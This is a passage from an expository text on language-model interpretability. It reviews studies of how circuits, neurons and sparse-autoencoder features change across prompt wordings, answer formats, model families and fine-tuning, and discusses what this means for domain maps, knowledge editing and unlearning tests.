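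Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task can perform another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. The tasks were addition, repeated sequences, the task with Mary and John, and one in which the model reads a list of objects in boxes and names the object in a given box. For each version, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others, using the faithfulness measure described earlier. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit scored lower than the new version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

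Across three models, 43 of 136 pairs of versions transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. Of these pairs, 101 came from the box task, but results on the other tasks were similar, with 15 of 35 pairs transferring in both directions.

The circuit depended strongly on the position of the relevant information. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for prompts that ask about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. If the dose question behaves the same way, moving the child's weight to the end of the sentence could change its map, even though the medicine and the arithmetic stay the same.

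Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

Rai and colleagues also show that a circuit can look sound even when its dataset mixes different processes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A circuit traced on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where the box task's own circuit scored 0.60. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 percent were in both separate circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the box circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The mixed circuit was mostly the two separate circuits combined, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

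A set of "medical" neurons could be a similar mixture if half of the medical questions require recall and half require calculation. The neurons in the set would then change with the proportion of each type of question, and averaging would hide the mixture, as it hid the guesses in Saynova and colleagues' experiment. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by their individual attribution scores before averaging, then tracing one circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms and test them by measuring each circuit's faithfulness.

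### New wording and new labels

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording against both reference points. They traced circuits in models that grade texts from 1 to 5, using a form of attribution patching that also covers connections between different tokens. For the wording test, they had Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and how far one sentence follows from another.

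They wrote two new versions of each prompt. The first rewords the instruction, for example from a question about how acceptable the sentence is to a request to rate its acceptability. The second also renames the fields, so that "Sentence" becomes "Input", and "Premise" and "Hypothesis" become "Statement A" and "Statement B". The table shows the percentage overlap of the top 100 connections. For random sets of connections, the overlap was below 7%.

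| Model and task | Two halves of the same data | Original and reworded | Original and renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, grammar | 76 | 68 | 50 |
| Qwen, similarity | 75 | 60 | 32 |
| Qwen, inference | 62 | 74 | 48 |
| Gemma, grammar | 35 | 56 | 34 |
| Gemma, similarity | 77 | 59 | 46 |
| Gemma, inference | 65 | 54 | 43 |
| Average | 65 | 62 | 42 |

On average, rewording the instruction changed the circuit about as much as using a different half of the data. Individual rows vary more, and in two of them the reworded circuit is above the supposed ceiling, probably for the reasons given earlier. Rewording may still have an effect, since a ceiling of 65 percent allows for a good deal of noise.

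Renaming the fields lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 28 points. This comparison is safer than the comparison of halves because both versions of the prompt contain the same questions. The second version also reworded the instruction, so the labels may not account for the whole drop. Still, a circuit with renamed fields overlapped with its original about as much as circuits for different judging tasks overlapped with each other (24 to 49 percent), so a researcher who compared only the connections could mistake renamed fields for a different task.

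Whole attention heads and MLPs changed less than the connections between them. After the fields were renamed, the circuits still shared 51 to 66 percent of these components.

A model can also learn to identify a domain partly by its template. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, giving each domain its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech such as noun, verb, adverb. They then tested the models on these facts in the pattern of their own domain and in that of another, such as a fact about a country in the pattern for musical genres.

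| Wording in OLMo-2 7B | Pattern of the same domain | Pattern of another domain |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase, with a new pattern | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Replacing words by their opposites made almost no difference to the rate of correct completion as long as the pattern stayed the same, while using a pattern from another domain lowered it by about 40 points. The model evidently relied on the pattern more than on the meaning of the sentence. Shaib and colleagues deliberately built the correlation between pattern and domain into the training data, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary models. They found a similar gap in an OLMo-2 7B model that they hadn't trained in this way. On a tweet sentiment test with synonyms substituted, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.48 under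 unfamiliar patterns. But they used the model's own performance to decide which patterns counted as familiar, which would produce some gap by itself.

These experiments measure behaviour and don't locate anything inside the models, but they create a problem for domain maps. A neuron that detects the sentence pattern of medical questions would pass both the selectivity test and the causal test, because it would be selective for medicine and removing it would harm the answers. Only medical questions with a different pattern would show that the neuron responds to the pattern rather than to medicine.

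### From a rating to a verdict

Changing the question format can change the answer. In one example from Feldhus and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

One study compared the circuits a model uses to give ratings with those it uses to give yes-or-no verdicts on the same texts. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for grammar in Gemma-3-12B, 3 were in both, 9 only in the rating circuit, and 5 only in the verdict circuit. The study interprets the shared part as the judgement itself and the rest as the parts that turn that judgement into a number or a word.

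To test this, Feldhus and colleagues recorded the activations of the shared components while the model gave a text a high rating, then copied them into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally get a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict became positive in at least 99 percent of cases on four of five tasks, and in 66 percent on the fifth. In Gemma-3-12B, it did so in 0 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the task. The researchers suggest that Gemma's later, format-specific components fail to pass the judgement on. They also acknowledge that the copied pattern may be specific to the rating format, in which case both formats use the same components, but the components carry different information in each.

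### The same fact in several formats

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) asks whether a model uses the same stored fact when the format changes. In a database, the question "What is the capital of France?" and the statement "Paris is the capital of France" lead to the same entry. If a language model worked like this, learning the fact in one format should make it available in every other format the model can handle.

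They tested this prediction on copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 105 points in training, using 230 facts of five kinds, such as capitals and official languages. Each fact was tested in six formats, with ten wordings per format: continuing a sentence, filling in a blank, answering an open question, choosing the right option, choosing the wrong option, and judging whether a statement is true. A fact counted as learned in a format once the average probability of the right answer, rescaled so that guessing gives 0, was above 0.6. A format counted as learned once at least 25 percent of the facts counted as learned in it.

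Let *E* stand for the point in training at which something is first learned. The prediction is

*E*(fact, format) ≤ max(*E*(fact, any other format), *E*(format))

Suppose the model can answer the open question about France after 90,000 steps, and learns to handle multiple choice in general after 99,000. It should then get the multiple-choice question about France right by step 99,000.

Of 1,380 combinations of fact and format, 1,031 were suitable for testing the prediction, and the prediction failed in 47.9 percent of these. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the failure rate was 50.3 percent. With looser and stricter thresholds for counting a fact as learned, the failure rate ranged from 33.5 to 50.9 percent across the two models.

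Excluding true-or-false judgements, facts that the model had learned by producing the answer appeared in other formats on time in 40 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 42 percent for facts it had learned by choosing between options. This makes sense, because a model can often eliminate wrong options without being able to name the right answer. When facts learned by choosing fail to appear in other formats, that is therefore weak evidence against a shared store.

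The test is also strict about timing. A format counts as learned when the model knows only a quarter of the facts in it, and a fact counts as a failure if the model learns it even one saved copy later, which is about 14,000 steps for most of the training. Some of the 47.9 percent may therefore reflect a format that the model was still learning.

Elhelo and colleagues add a statistical test that models the log probability of the right answer as the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the format, as they would expect from a single store. In the final model, 23 percent of the variance came from particular combinations of fact and format, which the sum can't explain. But a single store could produce such combinations too. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.99 in both formats for a well-known fact, but 0.90 in one and 0.50 in the other for a less familiar fact. The effect of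 the format then depends on the fact, although both facts may be in the same store with different strengths.

### Searching for separate parts

The more direct evidence comes from inside the models. Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask for each fact and format to satisfy several conditions at once. The mask is a list that marks every MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not.

The selected components must be necessary, meaning that setting them to zero should remove the answer to that fact in that format. They must also be sufficient. To test this, the researchers replace the subject's name with meaningless letters and copy in the components' activations from the original prompt, which should restore the answer. The components must also be specific, meaning that neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format. Finally, the mask should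 select as few components as possible.

The researchers first required the masks for one fact to share no components. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29 to 89 percent of its original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8 percent. Copying the activations recovered 69 to 102 percent of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject's name. Two other models, with 9 and 13 billion parameters, gave similar results on all five kinds of fact, as did a 27-billion-parameter model on the two kinds tested.

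One objection is that the training rewards separate masks. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to choose from, an optimiser might find a separate set for each format even if the model itself did not divide its neurons by format.

The researchers tested the masks on wordings that the training hadn't used, and included some new facts when measuring the effect on other facts. The masks therefore don't depend on the exact prompts. The researchers also repeated the training without forbidding shared components. The neurons selected for different formats still overlapped by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers. The ban on sharing therefore didn't cause the separation, but the specificity condition may have, because it was still in place and penalises any component whose removal harms another format.

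Their strongest reply is that if all formats used one store, removing it should harm the fact in every format. If each format had its own way of reading from the store, removing that part should harm every fact in the format. The masks do neither, so they must contain something particular to the combination of fact and format. Simple duplication can't explain this either, because if the model had interchangeable copies of the fact, removing one would harm nothing.

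However, a difference of degree can look like a separation. Suppose that in each of two prompt formats, the right answer's logit is 6 above that of the nearest wrong answer, and a set of neurons contributes 7 to this margin in the first format and 4 in the second. Removing the set lowers the margin to −1 in the first format, so the model's answer becomes wrong. In the second, the margin falls to 2, which still gives the right answer a probability of 0.88 when compared with that wrong answer alone. Judged by accuracy, the model seems to use the set only in the first format, although it uses it in both.

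Another control would be to treat two wordings of the same open question as if they were different formats. If the training found separate masks for them too, we could conclude little about formats from the separation. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related test, which is to exclude the components already found and search again for the same fact and format. Until somebody runs such tests, their results are good evidence that formats don't all depend equally on a fact's components, and weaker evidence that each format has its own copy of the fact.

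### Consequences for editing and unlearning

A developer who removes a dangerous fact may test the result only in the format used for the removal. That test probably isn't enough, since masks that removed what one format needs left the other formats nearly intact.

Step-by-step reasoning also recovered much of the loss. For the locations of landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20 to 72 percent when the model answered directly, and by 12 to 30 percent when it reasoned first. When the researchers instead removed the components of the other format that did the most harm, direct answers lost at most 8 percent and reasoned answers lost 11 to 31 percent. The model seems to draw on several formats' components while it reasons. These experiments removed components found by the masks instead of applying an existing unlearning method, so the size of the risk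 in practice is uncertain. A test of unlearning should at least include formats that were not used in the unlearning, with and without reasoning.

Edits can fail even without a change of format. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it gave Rome as the capital of Canada, but the edited model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. The edits worked in at least 96 percent of cases on the wording they targeted, but much less often on reversed facts and synonyms.

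### What could stay the same

A coarser map may remain stable even if the neurons change with the prompt. In Gemma-3-27B, two halves of the grammar data shared only 34 percent of their top connections but 65 percent of their components. However, a coarse map is also less informative. Every circuit that Hanna and colleagues found included every MLP, so a map of MLPs would have been perfectly stable but useless for telling tasks apart. The Microsoft team's claim that its curves depend little on prompt style has the same weakness, because the curves are so coarse.

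Directions may be a better choice. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, derive them from circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. They link two features in successive layers if both are active on the same prompt and have similar output directions. They keep links that are more common on, say, toxic prompts than on harmless ones, then average the output directions *d*ᵢ of the *n* linked features in each layer:

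*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *d*ᵢ

Adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden states in several layers reduced the unwanted behaviour on new prompts in two models.

Such an average can stay almost the same while the links behind it change. Suppose every feature's direction has length 1 and consists of a common part of length 0.6 and an individual part of length 0.8, at right angles to all the other parts. Two sets of 20 features that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. The cosine similarity of their averages is

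(0.36 + 0.016) / (0.36 + 0.032) ≈ 0.96

where 1 means the same direction. Even two sets with no features in common would have a similarity of 0.92, because averaging shrinks the individual parts and keeps the common one. Without a common part, the two sets that share 10 features would have a similarity of only 0.5. A direction is therefore steadier than a list of features only if the features have something in common, and a researcher can check this by deriving the direction again from new prompts.

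A stable direction for "medicine" might still represent only the topic of the prompt, so the map also has to record how interventions change the model's answers. A researcher could use open questions to find the components or direction for each domain, then intervene on them while the model answers multiple-choice questions. The researcher could compare the resulting drop in performance with the drop from intervening on components found with multiple-choice questions. If the two drops are similar in each domain, the map has survived the change of format, even if the two sets of components share few neurons.

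Some parts of a map may survive a change of prompt more easily than others. Han and colleagues found that the same neurons handle sums written in digits and in words, while Elhelo and colleagues found partly different components for the same fact in different formats. The two studies used different methods, and only the second deliberately looked for separate components. But if the contrast is real, the multiplication in the dose question could stay in the same place on the map when the prompt becomes a multiple-choice question, while the rule of 15 mg per kilogram moves.

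## Whether the map carries over to another model

Suppose an auditor has mapped the dose question in Mistral-7B and wants to use the map for Llama-3.1-70B. Both models have a neuron 500 in their tenth layer, but the two neurons share only that number. Training starts from random parameters, and chance largely decides which neuron takes on which function. Mistral-7B also has only about 0.46 million MLP neurons, while Llama-3.1-70B has about 2.3 million, so most neurons in the larger model couldn't be matched one-to-one with neurons in the smaller one.

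### Comparing relations instead of neurons

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing relations within each map, such as the overlap between tasks. If drug-dose tasks share many neurons with plain sums in both models, that part of the map carries over, even though the neurons are different. The damage matrix allows the same comparison and adds evidence about causes.

Depth can also be compared across models as a fraction of the total, so layer 16 of 32 corresponds to layer 40 of 80. This assumes that a deeper model spreads the same steps evenly over its layers, but it might instead retrieve a fact early and use the extra layers for something else. Relative depth varied in the maps by Marinescu and colleagues, where most medical knowledge was in the first half of one model and in the second half of two others.

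A researcher can also try to match the two models' features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from their hidden states. This comes closest to finding a counterpart for a single component, but it has its own difficulties.

### A rank correlation on a small example

Researchers can use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to compare two tables of overlaps. Here are invented overlaps, in percent, for four tasks in two models.

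| Pair of tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and drug doses | 14 | 20 |
| Emotions and beliefs | 9 | 8 |
| Drug doses and beliefs | 5 | 3 |
| Sums and beliefs | 4 | 6 |
| Drug doses and emotions | 3 | 4 |
| Sums and emotions | 2 | 1 |

We take every two rows and check whether both models put them in the same order. Model A has a higher overlap for sums and doses than for emotions and beliefs, and so does model B, so they agree. Six rows give 15 such comparisons. The models disagree on two of them, because the overlap of doses and beliefs is the third highest in model A but only the fifth highest in model B. The correlation is

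τ = (13 − 2) / 15 ≈ 0.73

A value of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The measure compares only the order of the overlaps, not their size. If we doubled every number for model B, τ would stay at 0.73, although the tasks in that model would share far more neurons.

### Six models and one set of tasks

Han and colleagues computed τ for every pair of their six models, using the tasks that both models could do. The average was 0.70 for the overlaps and 0.59 for the losses after ablation. Leaving ties aside, this means two models agree on the order in about 85 percent of comparisons for overlaps and about 80 percent for losses. The lower figure for losses isn't surprising, since nearly three quarters of the entries in a full damage matrix concern tasks from different domains, and most of those losses are so small that noise can easily change their order.

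The six models belong to four families, and only 2 of the 15 pairs consist of models from the same family, so shared ancestry can't explain most of the agreement.

The broad division into domains can't fully explain it either. Of the 1,035 pairs of tasks, 290 are within a domain. If two models agreed that all of these pairs overlap more than any pair across domains, but otherwise ordered the pairs at random, τ would be about 0.40. The models must also agree on finer details, such as which tasks within a domain are closest to each other or which domains share more neurons.

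Those details might come from the prompts. All six models received the same ones, and most of the physical tasks share a layout. If each model has neurons that respond to this layout, the overlap among physical tasks will be high in all of them. This would raise the correlation between models even if they reason about objects differently. A researcher could check by mapping one model with the original prompts and another with reworded ones.

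The correlation depends on the domain labels only indirectly, through Han and colleagues' choice of tasks to represent four domains. Six models could agree perfectly on how these tasks relate, but that would be no evidence about medicine, which the tasks don't cover. The models might also agree just as well on tasks based on a different theory of how to divide the mind.

It is also hard to say whether 0.70 is high, because the study doesn't report the correlation between two halves of one model's data. If that correlation were 0.75, the six models would be about as similar as the method can detect.

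The division is sharper in some models than in others. The loss within domains was 6.1 times the loss across domains in Mistral-Small-24B and 12.3 times in OLMo-2-32B. The two Qwen2.5 models had ratios of 11.4 and 11.2, though one is more than twice the size of the other. The ratio shows no clear trend with size across the six models, and we can't tell from these results whether the pattern holds in models with far more than 123 billion parameters.

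### An audit of 17 models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested four claimed parallels between language models and brains, using 17 models from five families with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Each claim rests on methods that researchers also use for domain maps, though none is about academic subjects. Only one claim held in the same form in every model. The others depended on model size, model family or how the researchers measured the effect.

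The clearest example concerns languages. Wu and colleagues looked for neurons selective for Chinese or English, set their activations to zero, and measured how much more the prediction error rose for that language than for the other. They ranked the neurons in two ways, by activation times gradient and by the difference in activation between the two languages. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant effect.

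| How they ranked the neurons | Chinese neurons | English neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 17 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Difference in activation | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

When neurons are ranked using the gradient, Chinese appears to have its own neurons and English usually doesn't. This contrast disappears when the ranking uses activations alone. Wu and colleagues call this a reversal, but the counts are equal, and they tried the activation-only ranking on only nine models.

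They also added the Chinese and English effects together, and the sum was significantly positive in all 17 models. However, the sum can be positive even when only one set of neurons mainly affects its own language. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English by 8.8, but removing the English neurons also harmed Chinese more, by 4.2 (not statistically distinguishable from zero), so the sum is 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6. Some separation between languages therefore seems common, but a map of one model is a poor guide to which languages have their own neurons in another.

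The results for number neurons were similarly mixed. Some neurons become steadily more active as a number grows, while others respond most to a middle value. When Wu and colleagues selected neurons by their linear correlation with the number, they found only steadily rising ones, because linear correlation can't favour neurons that peak in the middle. With a criterion that allowed either shape, they found peaked neurons in every model. These made up 43 percent of the 30 best-tuned neurons in Llama-3.1-70B, but none of the top 30 in Qwen2.5-72B. A finding about how one model represents the "20" in the dose question might therefore not hold in another model family, or might reflect only how the researcher selected the neurons.

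### Comparing the strength of an intervention

Wu and colleagues also examined steering, which is relevant to comparing a "medicine" direction across models. For a concept such as Paris, they subtracted the average hidden state of neutral sentences from that of sentences about Paris, added the result to the hidden states on new prompts, and measured whether words about Paris became more probable. With the usual settings, the effect grew steadily with model size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

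However, adding the same multiple of such a vector isn't the same intervention in each model. If the hidden state has a length of 50 in one model and 200 in another, adding a vector of length 10 changes the first by 20 percent and the second by 5 percent. In the Qwen3 models, the actual fraction varied between 12 and 27 percent, with no clear relation to size. Wu and colleagues therefore rescaled the intervention to

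*h*′ = *h* + *c* ‖*h*‖ · *d* / ‖*d*‖

where *d* is the concept's direction and ‖ ‖ stands for length. The added vector is then always the fraction *c* of the hidden state's length.

They also used some of the concepts to choose the layer and the strength separately for each model, then measured the effect on the rest. Steering still worked in every model, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The effect grew by 0.31 with each doubling of the parameters, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible. The original trend also disappeared when the researchers kept the raw units but used a stricter measure of the effect, so the units were not its only cause.

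The search compared only three depths in each of the five models, and the deepest, about 80 percent of the way through, was the best in every model. This doesn't establish that the best depth carries over between model sizes, because the search didn't test any deeper layers.

The finding that held in every model was that a probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at its name, explaining 43 to 68 percent of the variance. Wu and colleagues point out that this result requires no choice of neurons and no intervention, so it avoids the problems that affected the other findings. But it shows only what can be decoded, as do the domain curves that *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* reports for several models. The results that carry over most reliably between models may therefore be the weakest evidence that the models use the same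 knowledge.

### Telling model families apart

The functional networks from the earlier experiments with independent component analysis gave a different result. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, used them to detect whether one model derives from another. They ran both models on ten Wikipedia passages and extracted 64 networks from each, this time made up of hidden-state entries. Averaging a network's activity at each token gives a curve over the text. They correlated every curve from one model with every curve from the other and reported the highest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 correlations.

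This method compares the two models' responses to the same words, so their neurons don't need to match. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, along with an older measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high if inputs with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other.

| Compared with | Best network correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, its base model | 0.96 | 0.92 |
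| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| GLM4-9B | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.17 | 0.68 |

Models in the Qwen family resemble each other more than they resemble models from other families when compared by network correlation. But under CKA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is closer to the unrelated GLM4-9B than to a smaller model from its own series. Whether two models are similar inside therefore depends on the measure, so a claim that a map carries over should be stated together with the measure used.

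Architecture alone doesn't explain the similarity between models in the same family. Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as Llama2-7B, but their developers trained them from scratch on other data. Their best correlations with Llama2-7B's chat version were only 0.30 and 0.21.

Since the score is the best of 4,096 correlations, a high value shows only that the two models have at least one network in common. The other 63 could be unrelated. A low value is more informative, because it means that not even the closest pair of networks behaves alike. But some low values may arise because the calculation assumes that both models split a passage into the same tokens, and models from different families usually don't.

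These results are compatible with the agreement Han and colleagues found across model families. Two models can respond differently to individual words and still each use the same neurons for addition and multiplication, and separate ones for grammar. The relations between tasks would then carry over to another model even though the activity that produces them would not.

### Chinese neurons and mathematics

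Neurons with the same label in two models can also have different effects. Armstrong and colleagues silenced the 2 percent of neurons most selective for Chinese and gave the models school mathematics problems in English. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | No silencing | Random neurons silenced | Chinese neurons silenced | Difference from random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 34.0 | 34.7 | +0.7 |
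| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.7 | 36.0 | 34.7 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.3 | 29.3 | 19.3 | −10.0 |

Armstrong and colleagues think the "Chinese" neurons took on more mathematics in models that saw more Chinese mathematical text in training, but they assume how much each model saw and don't measure it. The order of the models is also odd if they are right, because we might expect the largest effect in the neurons of Qwen, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba.

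Noise could account for much of the difference. Each model answered only 150 problems, so 10 points correspond to 15 answers. If the two runs were independent samples, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 10 points, but both runs used the same problems, which should narrow that range. The baseline can also be unreliable, because each model was tested with only one random set, and in Qwen that set raised the score by 5.3 points.

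Llama-3.2-3B may simply be easier to disturb. It also lost the most when the researchers silenced its English neurons or its code neurons, although silencing its Spanish neurons had no more effect than silencing the random set. Repeating the test with more problems and many random sets would show whether the Chinese neurons have a different function in Llama. Until then, the result gives more reason to test each model separately than to draw conclusions about what these neurons do.

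### Matching features between dictionaries

Features may be a better basis for comparison than neurons, because researchers can describe each one in words. If both models have a feature for paracetamol, researchers could match the two. They first have to check whether two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model find the same features, since an autoencoder also starts from random parameters.

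*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) estimates each feature's chance of reappearing by training several more autoencoders with different random seeds and calculating the fraction that contain a match. Two features match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7. If 3 of 10 new autoencoders contain a match for the paracetamol feature, the estimate is 0.3.

The share of features that match between seeds depends heavily on how many features the autoencoder has. With only 15 features, about 93 percent matched, according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 92 percent for 512 features, 87 percent for 4,096 and 55 percent for 32,768. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent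 of their features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports the lowest figures, between 1 and 4 percent, for Gemma and Llama models, but it counted a match only if each feature was the other's nearest neighbour. The papers use different models and matching rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the large autoencoders that could contain a feature for a single drug seem to be the least repeatable.

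Two dictionaries can disagree on every feature and still cover the same information. Suppose one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The highest cosine similarity between features from the two sets is 2/3 (0.67), so nothing matches at a threshold of 0.7. Yet each set spans the whole three-dimensional space, so we can write any hidden state in it exactly with either set. If something similar happens in real models, a map of domains should record the space that a group of features spans rather than a list of individual features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also found that statistics over all the features were stable between seeds, even though hardly any individual features recurred.

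Two features that match in direction also aren't guaranteed to have the same effect on the model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) treats direction and effect as separate tests, and recommends reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect when removed. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed the effect test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper leaves open whether a feature that passes would also get the same name in the other dictionary, which a domain map would need.

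All of these experiments compared dictionaries for one model. Between two models, cosine similarity may be impossible to compute, since a hidden state might have 4,096 entries in one and 5,120 in the other. A researcher can instead give both models the same text and match features that are active on the same words. The match rate between dictionaries for one model that differ only in their seed then serves as the ceiling. If 30 percent of features match between two such dictionaries for Llama, a match rate of 25 percent between Llama and Qwen would mean that the models are nearly as similar as the method can show.

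### Changes within one model

Neuron 500 in a fine-tuned model corresponds naturally to neuron 500 in the original, because fine-tuning starts from the original's parameters. An auditor might therefore hope to reuse a map of a base model, which is trained only to predict text, after developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions.

There is some evidence that the map carries over from a base model to its chat version. The best network correlation between Llama2-7B and its chat version was 0.95, about the same as for Qwen. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which instruction tuning left most of a model's circuits in place, but they didn't map the base versions of their six main models.

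Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves some functions to different layers. In their instruction-tuned models, the neurons selective for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, while an earlier study of base models had found language neurons at both ends of the network. They call this comparison indirect because the two studies used different model families. Mapping the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same method would test this directly.

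Training on a particular subject might change the map more. Liu and colleagues compared the chat version of Llama2-7B with other models built on Llama2. The best correlation was 0.92 for Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens, mostly code, and 0.83 for Llemma, which was trained from Code Llama on about 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. It was 0.60 for Vicuna, a chatbot trained on 370 million more tokens than Llama2, so the amount of further training doesn't predict the change. The high scores also don't show that the networks for mathematics stayed the same, since a single unrelated network could produce a high score.

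Adapting a model to law or medicine generally shifts its activations, by an amount that varies between models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow domain creates strong biases in the activations, which a researcher can use to identify the domain. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) examines medical models and attributes their better answers to what it calls tuning vectors.

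A shift in activations can break a domain probe without changing the relations between domains. Suppose a probe labels a question "medicine" when *w* · *h* + *b* is positive, where *h* is the model's hidden state, and a legal question scores −1. If fine-tuning adds the same vector *v* to every hidden state, and *w* · *v* = 2, the legal question now scores +1 and the probe labels it "medicine". The distance between legal and medical questions hasn't changed, and subtracting 2 from *b* restores the probe's original scores. Fine-tuning could also move medical questions more than legal ones, and then changing *b* in this way would not be enough.

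To find out whether the causal map has changed, the auditor could silence the base model's medical neurons in the fine-tuned version. Suppose silencing them lowers the score on medical questions by 30 points in the base model but by only 12 in the fine-tuned one. The auditor would then search for medical neurons again in the fine-tuned model. If silencing the new set lowers the score by 30 points, the model still depends on a similar number of neurons for medicine, but many of them are different. If silencing the new set also lowers the score by only 12 points, the fine-tuned model probably spreads its medical knowledge over more neurons or keeps several copies of it.
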